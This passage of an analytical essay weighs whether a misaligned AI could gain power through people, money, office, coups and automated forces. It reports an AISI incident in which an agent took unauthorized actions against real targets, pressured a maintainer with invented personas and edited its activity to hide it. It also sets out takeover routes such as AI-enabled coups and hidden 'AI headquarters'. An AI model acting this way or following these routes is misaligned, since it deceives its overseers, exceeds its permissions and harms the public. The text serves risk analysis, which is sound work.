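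An arrested recruit can't lead the police to a wallet owner he has never met, and the Wagner contacts in the London case stayed free. A sponsor that can do without everyone involved can start again. But it can't build an organization that way, because the people who have learned the work are in prison.

### The maintainer who said no

AISI's tests in July 2026 produced the clearest case so far of an AI agent trying to get a stranger to help it do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

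In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. Volunteer maintainers decide what goes into such a project, so the agent invented several people and used them to press one of the maintainers for approval. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

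In the 2023 TaskRabbit test, researchers decided that GPT-4 should hire a person, whereas this agent decided by itself to involve people and kept trying after they resisted. One agent also left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, though nobody had arranged for them to cooperate.

The setup encouraged much of this. AISI had left internet access open, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The public account still rests mainly on AISI's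 own investigation, since an outside review by METR is still only planned and AISI declined an interview with Scientific American.

The refusal is only somewhat reassuring, because a maintainer expects bad code from strangers, can read it before deciding, and loses nothing by refusing. AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. A tired clerk might be easier to convince if the request looked routine. But the agent asked for a single click from someone already at a computer. Asking a stranger to commit a crime in person is a much bigger request, and the incident provides no evidence that an agent could persuade someone to do it.

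### Who is guilty when software does the hiring

Joshua Krook, a legal scholar, argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if an agent finds a worker who doesn't know the errand is part of a crime, possibly nobody would be guilty.

Under English law, most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty mind. A person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime is an "innocent agent", and whoever used them is guilty instead. In an old case that Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and handed the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

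If an AI system takes Saunders' place, the guilt passes to something the law treats as property. The system has no guilty mind in the legal sense and can't stand trial. Its user may have asked only for a way to make money, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

He examines the liability of four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker) in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds a party clearly liable in one, where the user deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable. The AI agent itself accounts for five of those nine, so the count makes the liability gap look wider than it is and doesn't mean that nobody would be liable for nearly half of all such crimes.

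The gap is also narrower for acts that are obviously illegal. Someone who burns down a warehouse for an AI system is guilty of arson, whoever the client is. In the London case, the defense argued that the men who did not know about the Russian connection should not get longer sentences because of it. The judge disagreed, comparing them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without asking what is in it. His crime is more serious if the case holds medicine for a dying patient than if it holds somebody's lunch, even though he didn't know what was inside. Her ruling concerns the length of a sentence, so it wouldn't make a courier guilty if he thought the job was honest. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it is at greater legal risk, because a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

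Krook wants to close the rest of the gap with strict liability, which makes people liable without proof of intent. Britain's Animals Act 1971 already applies it to the keeper of a dangerous animal that hurts someone, and he suggests treating the user of an agent known to be dangerous similarly. He also proposes strict liability for developers for harm to society at large, and would let courts infer a company's recklessness from its safety procedures. His proposal to hold workers strictly liable where the risks are common knowledge is the hardest to defend, because somebody paid $25 to collect a parcel can't investigate the client and might be the only person the police can find.

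Others would hold the AI system itself responsible. Krook objects that a user can open a new session after a punishment, and that penalizing a whole model also affects copies that did nothing wrong. One proposal he discusses would group a person's agents into a kind of corporation, whose money a court could take. This might work for agents with an identifiable owner, but a system that had escaped its owner would have no reason to join.

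The gap matters most for its effect on users and developers, who could prevent such crimes but have less reason to supervise an agent if they aren't held responsible for the harm it causes. The gap protects the agent itself less than one might expect, because the police can stop a crime, seize the goods and ask a company to close an account without convicting anyone. They may even find the case easier when the worker is innocent, because a courier who has just learned what was in the box has less reason than an accomplice to keep quiet and can show them every message he received.

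## Political power: persuasion, money, office and obedience

An AI system that hires a criminal risks police action, and one that holds stablecoins risks having the issuer freeze them. A system with political power would be less exposed to both risks, because it could influence the laws and the people who enforce them. It would also gain physical capacity without having to build it, since governments already own buildings, vehicles and weapons.

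### Why rulers depend on other people

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume asked how a few people can govern so many. Because the governed are always stronger, he concluded that every government, even the most brutal, rests on opinion. He wrote that a Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion.

The German sociologist Max Weber defined domination as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. He thought rulers depend above all on their staff, and that pay and fear alone do not keep a staff loyal for long. The staff also have to believe that the ruler has a right to command, because of tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, or rules that attach authority to an office.

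Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1970) that power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. A gun can make one person obey, but a ruler needs many people willing to carry guns for him. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which could let a single man with a button destroy whomever he pleased.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned this idea into a strategy for resisting dictators. A ruler's money, information and police all come from people who could stop providing them. These people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, or because they doubt they could do anything else. Sharp thought organized resistance could weaken each motive.

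The German coup of March 1920 went much as Sharp's theory would predict. Rebel troops occupied Berlin without a fight and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. Other civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not pay out money on his signature, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days, even though he had soldiers in the streets, which no AI system has.

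Refusal works only against a ruler who needs the people who refuse. Johan Galtung, who studied nonviolent resistance, pointed out that an occupier who wants the land but not the inhabitants' labor has little to fear from a strike. An AI system would likewise need some people's cooperation much more than others'. It could try to persuade those people, buy influence over them, hold an office they obey, or take control of automated forces that have replaced human ones.

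### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the effects below are shifts in agreement compared with that group.

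| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The human debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's in the same experiment.

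The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

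The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

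### From a changed opinion to a changed election

Persuasion appears much weaker in field experiments on real campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidates Americans choose in general elections.

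The two findings are compatible because the experiments measured persuasion under different conditions. In Britain, participants were paid to spend 15 minutes on a proposal that many had hardly considered. American voters in October usually know which party they prefer, hear from both sides and can turn canvassers away. They also have weeks before they vote in which they may forget any one message.

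Trials of AI conversations about candidates fall between the two. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. The American effect is small but larger than most estimates for television advertisements, so the estimate of zero effect from older campaigns may be too low for AI. However, participants had again agreed to take part, and the trials measured stated preferences rather than votes.

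A rough calculation shows how these effects could change an election. If a million people vote and a candidate trails by two percentage points, the gap is 20,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides closes it by two votes, so the candidate needs just over 10,000 switches to win. Assume that a one-point shift on a study's scale produces one switch per 100 conversations, which is probably generous.

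| Effect assumed | Source of the figure | Conversations needed | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 points | British policy attitudes after months | 526,000 | 53% |
| 3.9 points | American candidate preference | 256,000 | 26% |
| 12.9 points | British policy attitudes at once | 77,500 | 8% |

Holding 256,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would take human canvassers about 60,000 hours, while software could hold them all in an evening at little cost. The main obstacle is finding a quarter of the electorate willing to talk that long, and better arguments do not remove it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the reach of political messages varies far more than their persuasiveness. Platforms can also block a system's accounts, and the opposing candidate can use AI too.

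Some elections are much closer than this one. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes, and at the lowest rate in the table, about 14,000 conversations would have changed the result. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be that close, so a system trying to exploit a narrow margin would have to campaign in many places.

Better targeting could help an AI system persuade voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the labor group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. An AI system would be well suited to such experiments, which require patience and statistics, but it would still need voters to answer.

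A system could also try to persuade a few officials instead of the electorate. A minister's adviser or the engineer who decides whether to shut a model down may talk to it every day, so it would not need to win their attention. The British experiments are weaker evidence here because they involved strangers and a £1 decision. An official risking her career has more reason to check what she hears, and usually has colleagues who can tell her she is wrong.

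### Users who fought for GPT-4o

Some people become attached to an AI system without being recruited. Truth Terminal attracted followers by being funny, and OpenAI's GPT-4o attracted them by being warm. Users' campaign to keep GPT-4o available is the clearest case so far of people organizing on a model's behalf without pay.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company soon restored the model for paying customers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model. It announced a second retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

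The second campaign was better organized but failed. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". OpenAI had already justified the retirement on the grounds that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, but few enough that the company could disappoint them. OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, which gave it a reason to retire the model.

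The campaigners had different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds signs of personal attachment in 27 percent of 1,482 posts from the campaign. Other users had built their work around the model or resented losing the choice. In a larger collection of about 57,400 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classes 11 percent as concerned with collective action and 10 percent with users' rights and the governance of AI.

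The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. There is no evidence that the model planned the campaign, and people who want a model to stay have not agreed to follow its instructions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, even without intending to. A misaligned system that wanted defenders could presumably gain more by asking users for support.

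Devotion would also matter more if supporters had a copy of the model. OpenAI never released GPT-4o's weights, so users could only petition the company. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) says developers could still reach the model through the company's programming interface. If a loved model's weights were published, a few hundred supporters could pay to keep it running, and its developer could ask them to stop but couldn't switch it off.

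### Money that lost elections

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. His advertisements made him a serious contender within weeks, but he then had to debate his rivals on stage, and he did badly. On Super Tuesday, when 14 states and American Samoa voted, he won only American Samoa, and he withdrew the next day.

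Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is a closer parallel to a program with a crypto fortune. He openly gave about $40 million in the 2022 election cycle. A committee he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who lost an Oregon primary by a wide margin. But Bankman-Fried did get meetings with senior officials and with the lawmakers writing a crypto bill.

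That access ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The bill stalled, politicians hurried to give his donations away, and FTX's new managers asked for the money back. Prosecutors said he had funded donations with customers' deposits and made some of them through colleagues to hide their source. A politician who learned that a donation came from a runaway AI would have even more reason to return it and to avoid whoever had arranged it.

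Heavy spending failed again in the November 2026 midterm elections. The 20 largest donors spent around $2 billion, according to *From Maine to Michigan to Texas, 'Rise of Real Economic Populism'* (2026), published by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Opposition to the AI industry and its data centers helped several Democrats, so the money probably hurt some candidates.

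### Money that bought access

The crypto industry has the best recent record of turning money into policy. It spends mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, or political committee that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and two affiliates spent about $133 million in the 2024 cycle, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. They spent more than $40 million of that helping Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticized the industry.

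The committees also spent about $10 million supporting Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and slightly more supporting Ruben Gallego in Arizona, both Democrats. In 2025 both voted for the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that the industry wanted. The votes alone do not show that the money changed their minds.

CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) reports that crypto groups spent more than $64 million against Brown when he ran again in 2026, and that he won by about four points. He had lost by about the same margin two years earlier, when the groups spent $24 million less. The national turn against the Republicans mattered more than the extra money. But the spending may have influenced what Brown said. He had softened his tone, telling the New York Times that crypto had a role in the economy.

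Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political committee, started with more than $100 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that it mostly backed likely winners and lost its riskier bets. That record is weak evidence about whether money wins elections, but the spending can still buy goodwill from the winners. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused the committee of trying to frighten lawmakers away from regulation. Such a threat works even if the money changes no election, as long as lawmakers are unsure whether it could.

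Spending was more effective in primaries, where few people vote and party loyalty does not decide the outcome. Miller and colleagues attribute Alex Bores's defeat in a House primary to the industry's spending. Bores is a New York lawmaker who wrote AI safety legislation. Public First, a rival network that favors stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee survive a challenge.

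Donating also makes it easier to meet officials. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with the group's members. Senior officials agreed three to four times as often when the request mentioned that those members were donors. An AI system with good arguments would benefit from such access, though a person would probably have to attend the meeting.

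The successful donors had several advantages besides money. Crypto companies employ lobbyists and lawyers who can turn a general wish into the text of a bill. Few voters cared about stablecoins in 2024, so a lawmaker could help the industry without angering anyone. The companies will also be around for the next election, which makes their promises and threats believable.

An AI system would struggle to match this openly. American law forbids foreigners to donate and makes it a crime to donate in another person's name. Super PACs can accept money from companies, so a program that controlled a company through a human proxy might get around the rules, but the proxy would risk prison. Voters may have closed this route in Montana. Sunrise Movement's *Youth Vote Delivers Historic Victories in Michigan and Nationwide* includes a report that more than 65 percent of Montana voters chose to bar "artificial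 persons", including companies and trusts, from donating to campaigns. Courts may still overturn the measure.

Money could be more useful to a system when a legitimate industry already shares its goals. If the system wanted lighter rules on data centers, it could add its money to that of companies that want the same thing, without revealing any other goals. It would have little chance of buying a law that helped only itself.

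### An AI minister and three AI candidates

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had been answering questions on the government's website since January. It appears on screens as a woman in traditional dress. A video of it addressing parliament caused such an uproar that the session ended within half an hour.

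DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that, despite the announcement, the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, so Diella has no vote in the cabinet and no official has to obey it.

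The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), a state body, runs Diella's software, which relies on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. DW wrote in 2026 that, a year later, there was still no public evidence that Diella made decisions by itself. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the government has not fully explained what Diella will do with tenders. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group, though not the contract for Diella, and the investigation continues. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony of a minister meant to fight corruption marking its anniversary during this scandal.

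Rama was still promoting the project in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). If Diella ever scores bids, its designers at AKSHI will have more say over the results than the avatar's title suggests.

AI candidates have been in a similar position, because a human has had to stand for election on their behalf.

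| Candidate | Election | Person on the ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI mayor" | Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | Third, with about 4,000 votes |
| AI Steve | Brighton Pavilion, Britain, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 votes, about 3 percent |

Miller promised to let VIC make all the decisions, but he would have had no legal obligation to do so. OpenAI also closed the account that VIC ran on because its rules prohibited using its models for campaigning. If a mayor had depended on the chatbot, OpenAI could have halted his administration in the same way.

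These results are weak evidence about how people will vote in ten years. The candidates were novelties, and voters may grow more willing to trust software. A parliament could also remove the legal barrier by amending the constitution. An AI could then hold office legally, and officials who obey an office because the rules say so, which is Weber's third kind of authority, might continue to obey it.

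Advice is a less visible way to influence a government, and it requires no change in the law. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he regularly asked AI chatbots for a second opinion. Suppose an AI system ranks bids for a ministry and a busy official approves whichever bid is ranked first. Until somebody checks the rankings, the system in practice chooses the winner, even though the official has the authority. Its influence would be large in routine matters and probably smaller in disputed ones, because losing bidders have lawyers and a reason to examine the decision closely.

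### Coups as coordination games

Elections and offices give power over people who accept the rules. A coup replaces leaders by breaking those rules, usually with the help of part of the army.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are better understood as coordination games than as battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which go to the side that more officers prefer. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Singh's evidence includes interviews about coups in Ghana and data on coup attempts around the world in the second half of the twentieth century.

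The table shows the simplest version, with two commanders. The first number in each cell is A's gain, and the second is B's.

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both commanders prefer the government, because each gets 3 if both stay loyal. But if A expects B to join the coup, A does better by joining too, which gives him 2, than by fighting B, which gives him 0. If A thinks B will join with probability q, A can expect 2q from joining and 3(1 − q) from staying loyal, so he joins if q is above 60 percent. A plotter therefore has to convince each commander that the other has already accepted the coup, even if neither of them likes it.

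Coup plotters rush to seize radio and television stations. In Turkey in July 2016, rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster and forced a presenter to announce that the military was in charge. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call on a journalist's phone and urged people to take to the streets, and the coup had collapsed by morning.

Singh's account gives some support to the view that digital control is enough. Expectations spread through phones and networks, and an AI system that controlled these could forge orders, silence the president or tell each commander that the others had joined. Such a system could need far less force than a plotter who has to win a battle.

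But officers who trained together can check a forged message with a few phone calls. If fakes became common, they would trust unexpected broadcasts less and rely more on colleagues they could meet in person, where a program has the least influence. The AI would also need a leader whom the commanders would support. They might accept a general they know, but he would then control the army, and the AI would have to depend on his gratitude.

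The same logic could help a system already in charge. People may obey a ruler nobody likes as long as each expects the rest to obey. An AI that gradually came to direct a government's work could benefit from such expectations without commanding any soldiers. Officials who wanted to disobey would first have to find out whether others felt the same.

### When soldiers and officials are machines

All these difficulties come from the need for human cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need. Even dictators today need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did this work, a small group or even one person could take power without their cooperation.

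They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the likeliest to try. Three developments would make an attempt easier:

- An AI workforce might be loyal to one leader instead of the law.
- Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government then buys.
- A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

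In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Wiblin and Davidson discuss several ways to seize power with AI. Plotters could turn an existing army's machines against the government or build a force of their own. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on his power step by step.

In most of these scenarios, an army buys the robots, maintains them and gives software the authority to direct them. A misaligned AI that controlled the software would gain physical capacity that the army had spent years and billions building, without having to solve the problems that stopped Luna or the agents on RentAHuman. It would depend on human trust until the army handed over that authority, but much less afterward.

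Replacing people with copies of one model is risky because the copies are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a plotter needs all ten units of a garrison, and each human commander has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is only 11 percent (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). If ten copies of a model with the same 20 percent chance of refusing all make the same choice, the chance that all ten comply is 80 percent. Real commanders influence one another, which narrows the difference. The correlation can also work against the plotter, since a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse in every unit.

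The most practical objection is that no army is close to operating without people. Robots can reliably do only narrowly defined tasks, and human crews arm, fuel and repair them. Generals who worry about coups also have reasons to keep people in command and to buy from several suppliers. But these reasons weaken if a rival's automated forces react faster than humans can. A plotter would also need only enough machines to control a capital, rather than a fully automated army.

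Sharp's followers could answer that people would still run the power stations and factories, so a general strike might defeat a robot garrison as one defeated Kapp in 1920. That strike worked within days because Kapp immediately needed officials and a functioning city. A garrison with spare parts and fuel for a few months could outlast many strikes, and its ruler could use force against strikers without worrying that troops would refuse. Workers would still have leverage, but it would take effect slowly and decline as machines took over their jobs.

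Another objection, from a commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, is that a person who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. He would have to trust the AI systems to seize the state, and could not easily use people to keep them in check during the coup. Hume's emperor could at least talk to his guards and promote the ones he trusted, but a ruler whose guards were all copies of one model would have no others to call on if that model turned against him.

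## Whether greater intelligence would remove the bottlenecks

Most of the evidence comes from criminals, states and the AI systems of the past few years. A much more capable system would probably succeed where bad planning made them fail, but it might do no better where they failed for other reasons. The dispute about digital control is largely over which failures were caused by bad planning.

### The case that digital control is enough

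The argument rests on four claims:

1. A system that can reach people and machines over the internet can get physical work done without a body.
2. If it is clever enough, it needs very few helpers.
3. If it is only about as clever as people, it can make up for that in numbers.
4. There are so many routes to power that blocking several of them is not enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claims about access and cleverness in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that an AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention that a language model accidentally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

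Neither example fully shows how an AI system could gain durable leverage. A crime boss in prison usually built his organization before his arrest, and its members outside can punish anyone who ignores him. A new AI system would have to build its organization through digital control alone. The people at the parade did something they already wanted to do, and then they went home.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, so a capable system could take over existing robots. Companies might even put AI systems in charge of whole fleets. The longer AI takes to become clever, the more robots there will be to take over. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might not need robots at all, since a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. This claim, which nobody can test yet, depends most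 heavily on intelligence, because the system's plan would have to work with hardly any people, equipment or chances to correct mistakes.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay bases the claim on the number of AI copies and doesn't assume that any of them is a genius. He adapts two figures from a forecasting report by Cotra. Training the first AI system that can do any remote job would take about 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, of running time for one copy. The hardware that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 or 10 percent of the world's working-age population. A tenfold error in either figure would change the number of copies tenfold.

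These copies would start out on their developer's computers, where people could switch them off. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the copies might stay on a company's servers and pretend to do ordinary work. Once the site had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

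By Karnofsky's figures, an H100 chip, which performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, could run ten copies. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and about 100 megawatts, as much electricity as some 80,000 American homes use. Nobody could hide a building that size, but data centers this large are now common, so the allies would only need to hide whom it served.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues that an AI could gain power by many routes. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it to make money or keep up with a rival. One system might gain power alone, or many might gain it gradually. If four independent routes each had a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 34 percent (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34). But real routes overlap. If all four require a safe place for servers, the chance that at least one works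 can't be higher than the chance of finding such a place.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists many of the same routes, including hacking, money, human labor, social influence and automated infrastructure, partly to show how much could get in the way. A system that outperforms every individual expert may still lose to a large organization with good equipment and its own AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises, likewise treats seeking power and permanently disempowering humanity as separate claims.

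Even so, in May 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent. That figure also depends on whether anyone builds such systems and whether they are misaligned, so it doesn't measure how likely a system that tried to take power would be to succeed.

### The case that it is not enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they argue that people gained theirs mainly through tools and institutions. On this view, AI also makes the people who use it more powerful, so a misaligned system would be competing with people aided by AI. They also expect AI to do little better than trained people at some important tasks, such as forecasting political events and persuading others to act against their own interests.

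The persuasion forecast looks weaker after the British experiments in which an AI outperformed professional canvassers, though participants were asked to make only a small sacrifice.

*Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, quotes their prediction that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. One reason is that organizations try a new system in minor roles before they trust it with important ones, so a system that behaves badly early on never gets an important role. A possible objection is that a system that understands this will behave well until it is given one.

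The RAND study of extinction started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. The study could not rule out every route to extinction, but it found that causing it would be immensely difficult. This finding has limited bearing on leverage, because an AI seeking obedience would not have to reach everyone.

A more general objection is that running experiments, building things and earning trust take time however clever the planner is. Suppose a project needs six years of thought and four years of building and testing. A planner that thinks instantly would still take four years instead of ten, which is only two and a half times as fast. It could finish sooner only by shortening the building and testing.

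Greater intelligence can reduce the need for physical testing, because a good designer needs fewer prototypes and simulations can replace some experiments. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) notes that a new factory usually takes one to two years to build, but that very ambitious projects, such as Tesla's plant in Shanghai, have taken less than a year. The city's government wanted that plant and helped with land, permits and loans, so the speed depended on cooperation as well as planning.

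Building trust can be harder to speed up. A landlord who wants to see three years of accounts won't accept a brilliant business plan instead. A system with money could avoid the wait by having a human proxy buy an old company with good accounts, but it would then depend on the proxy.

Those who think digital control is enough can reply more convincingly that people are already doing the slow work of building data centers, robots and automated factories for their own reasons. A system that can take these over doesn't have to build its own. Their opponents can answer that the people who built these things can usually take them back.

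### Intelligence, scale and time

The bottlenecks in earlier sections respond differently to a more intelligent system, more copies of it, or more time. The entries below are judgments, and some could be wrong.

| Bottleneck | More intelligence | More copies | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin with few buyers | Helps the holder avoid such coins | No help, since all copies sell to the same buyers | Helps if new buyers arrive |
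| No legal person to sign or sue | Helps find a proxy | Little help | Helps if the law changes |
| An unfamiliar industrial plant | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps until somebody finds the intruder |
| Work the client can't see | Helps detect fakes | Helps compare reports | Helps once there are cameras and sensors |
| Lenient management of staff | Helps, with different training | Little help | Helps as the manager learns |
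| Recruits who cheat or confess | Helps choose them | More recruits mean more witnesses | Can help or hurt |
| People who won't obey | Helps persuade some | Reaches more people | Helps if they come to rely on the system |
| Too few robots and factories | Helps design them | Adds designers, not builders | Helps a lot |

Greater intelligence would help most with hacking, management and detecting fake photos. These are mainly problems of skill, and AI systems are improving quickly at related tasks. Greater intelligence would help least with legal standing, because that depends on what other people recognize. For example, even a brilliant lawyer needs a license to represent a client in court.

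Copies of an AI help with work that splits into independent parts, such as studying a thousand plants. But they may make secrecy harder, because each copy needs hardware.

Time has the largest effect on the physical and political bottlenecks, but people can also use that time to find the system, replace it or improve their defenses. The system benefits from waiting only if people come to depend on it faster than they become able to control it.

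### Directing workers, then building robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in three stages. AI systems would first direct human labor. Robots would then take over the work, including making more robots. Much later, very small machines might build objects almost atom by atom. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

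The first stage is the arrangement that Cotra and Lee discussed, in which an AI directs workers through cameras and earpieces. It needs no progress in robotics. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

- Individual workers would become about twice as productive.
- Companies would become about three times as productive, because AI would run them better.
- The number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs.

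The product is 12, rounded to about 10. The summary posted online with *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years.

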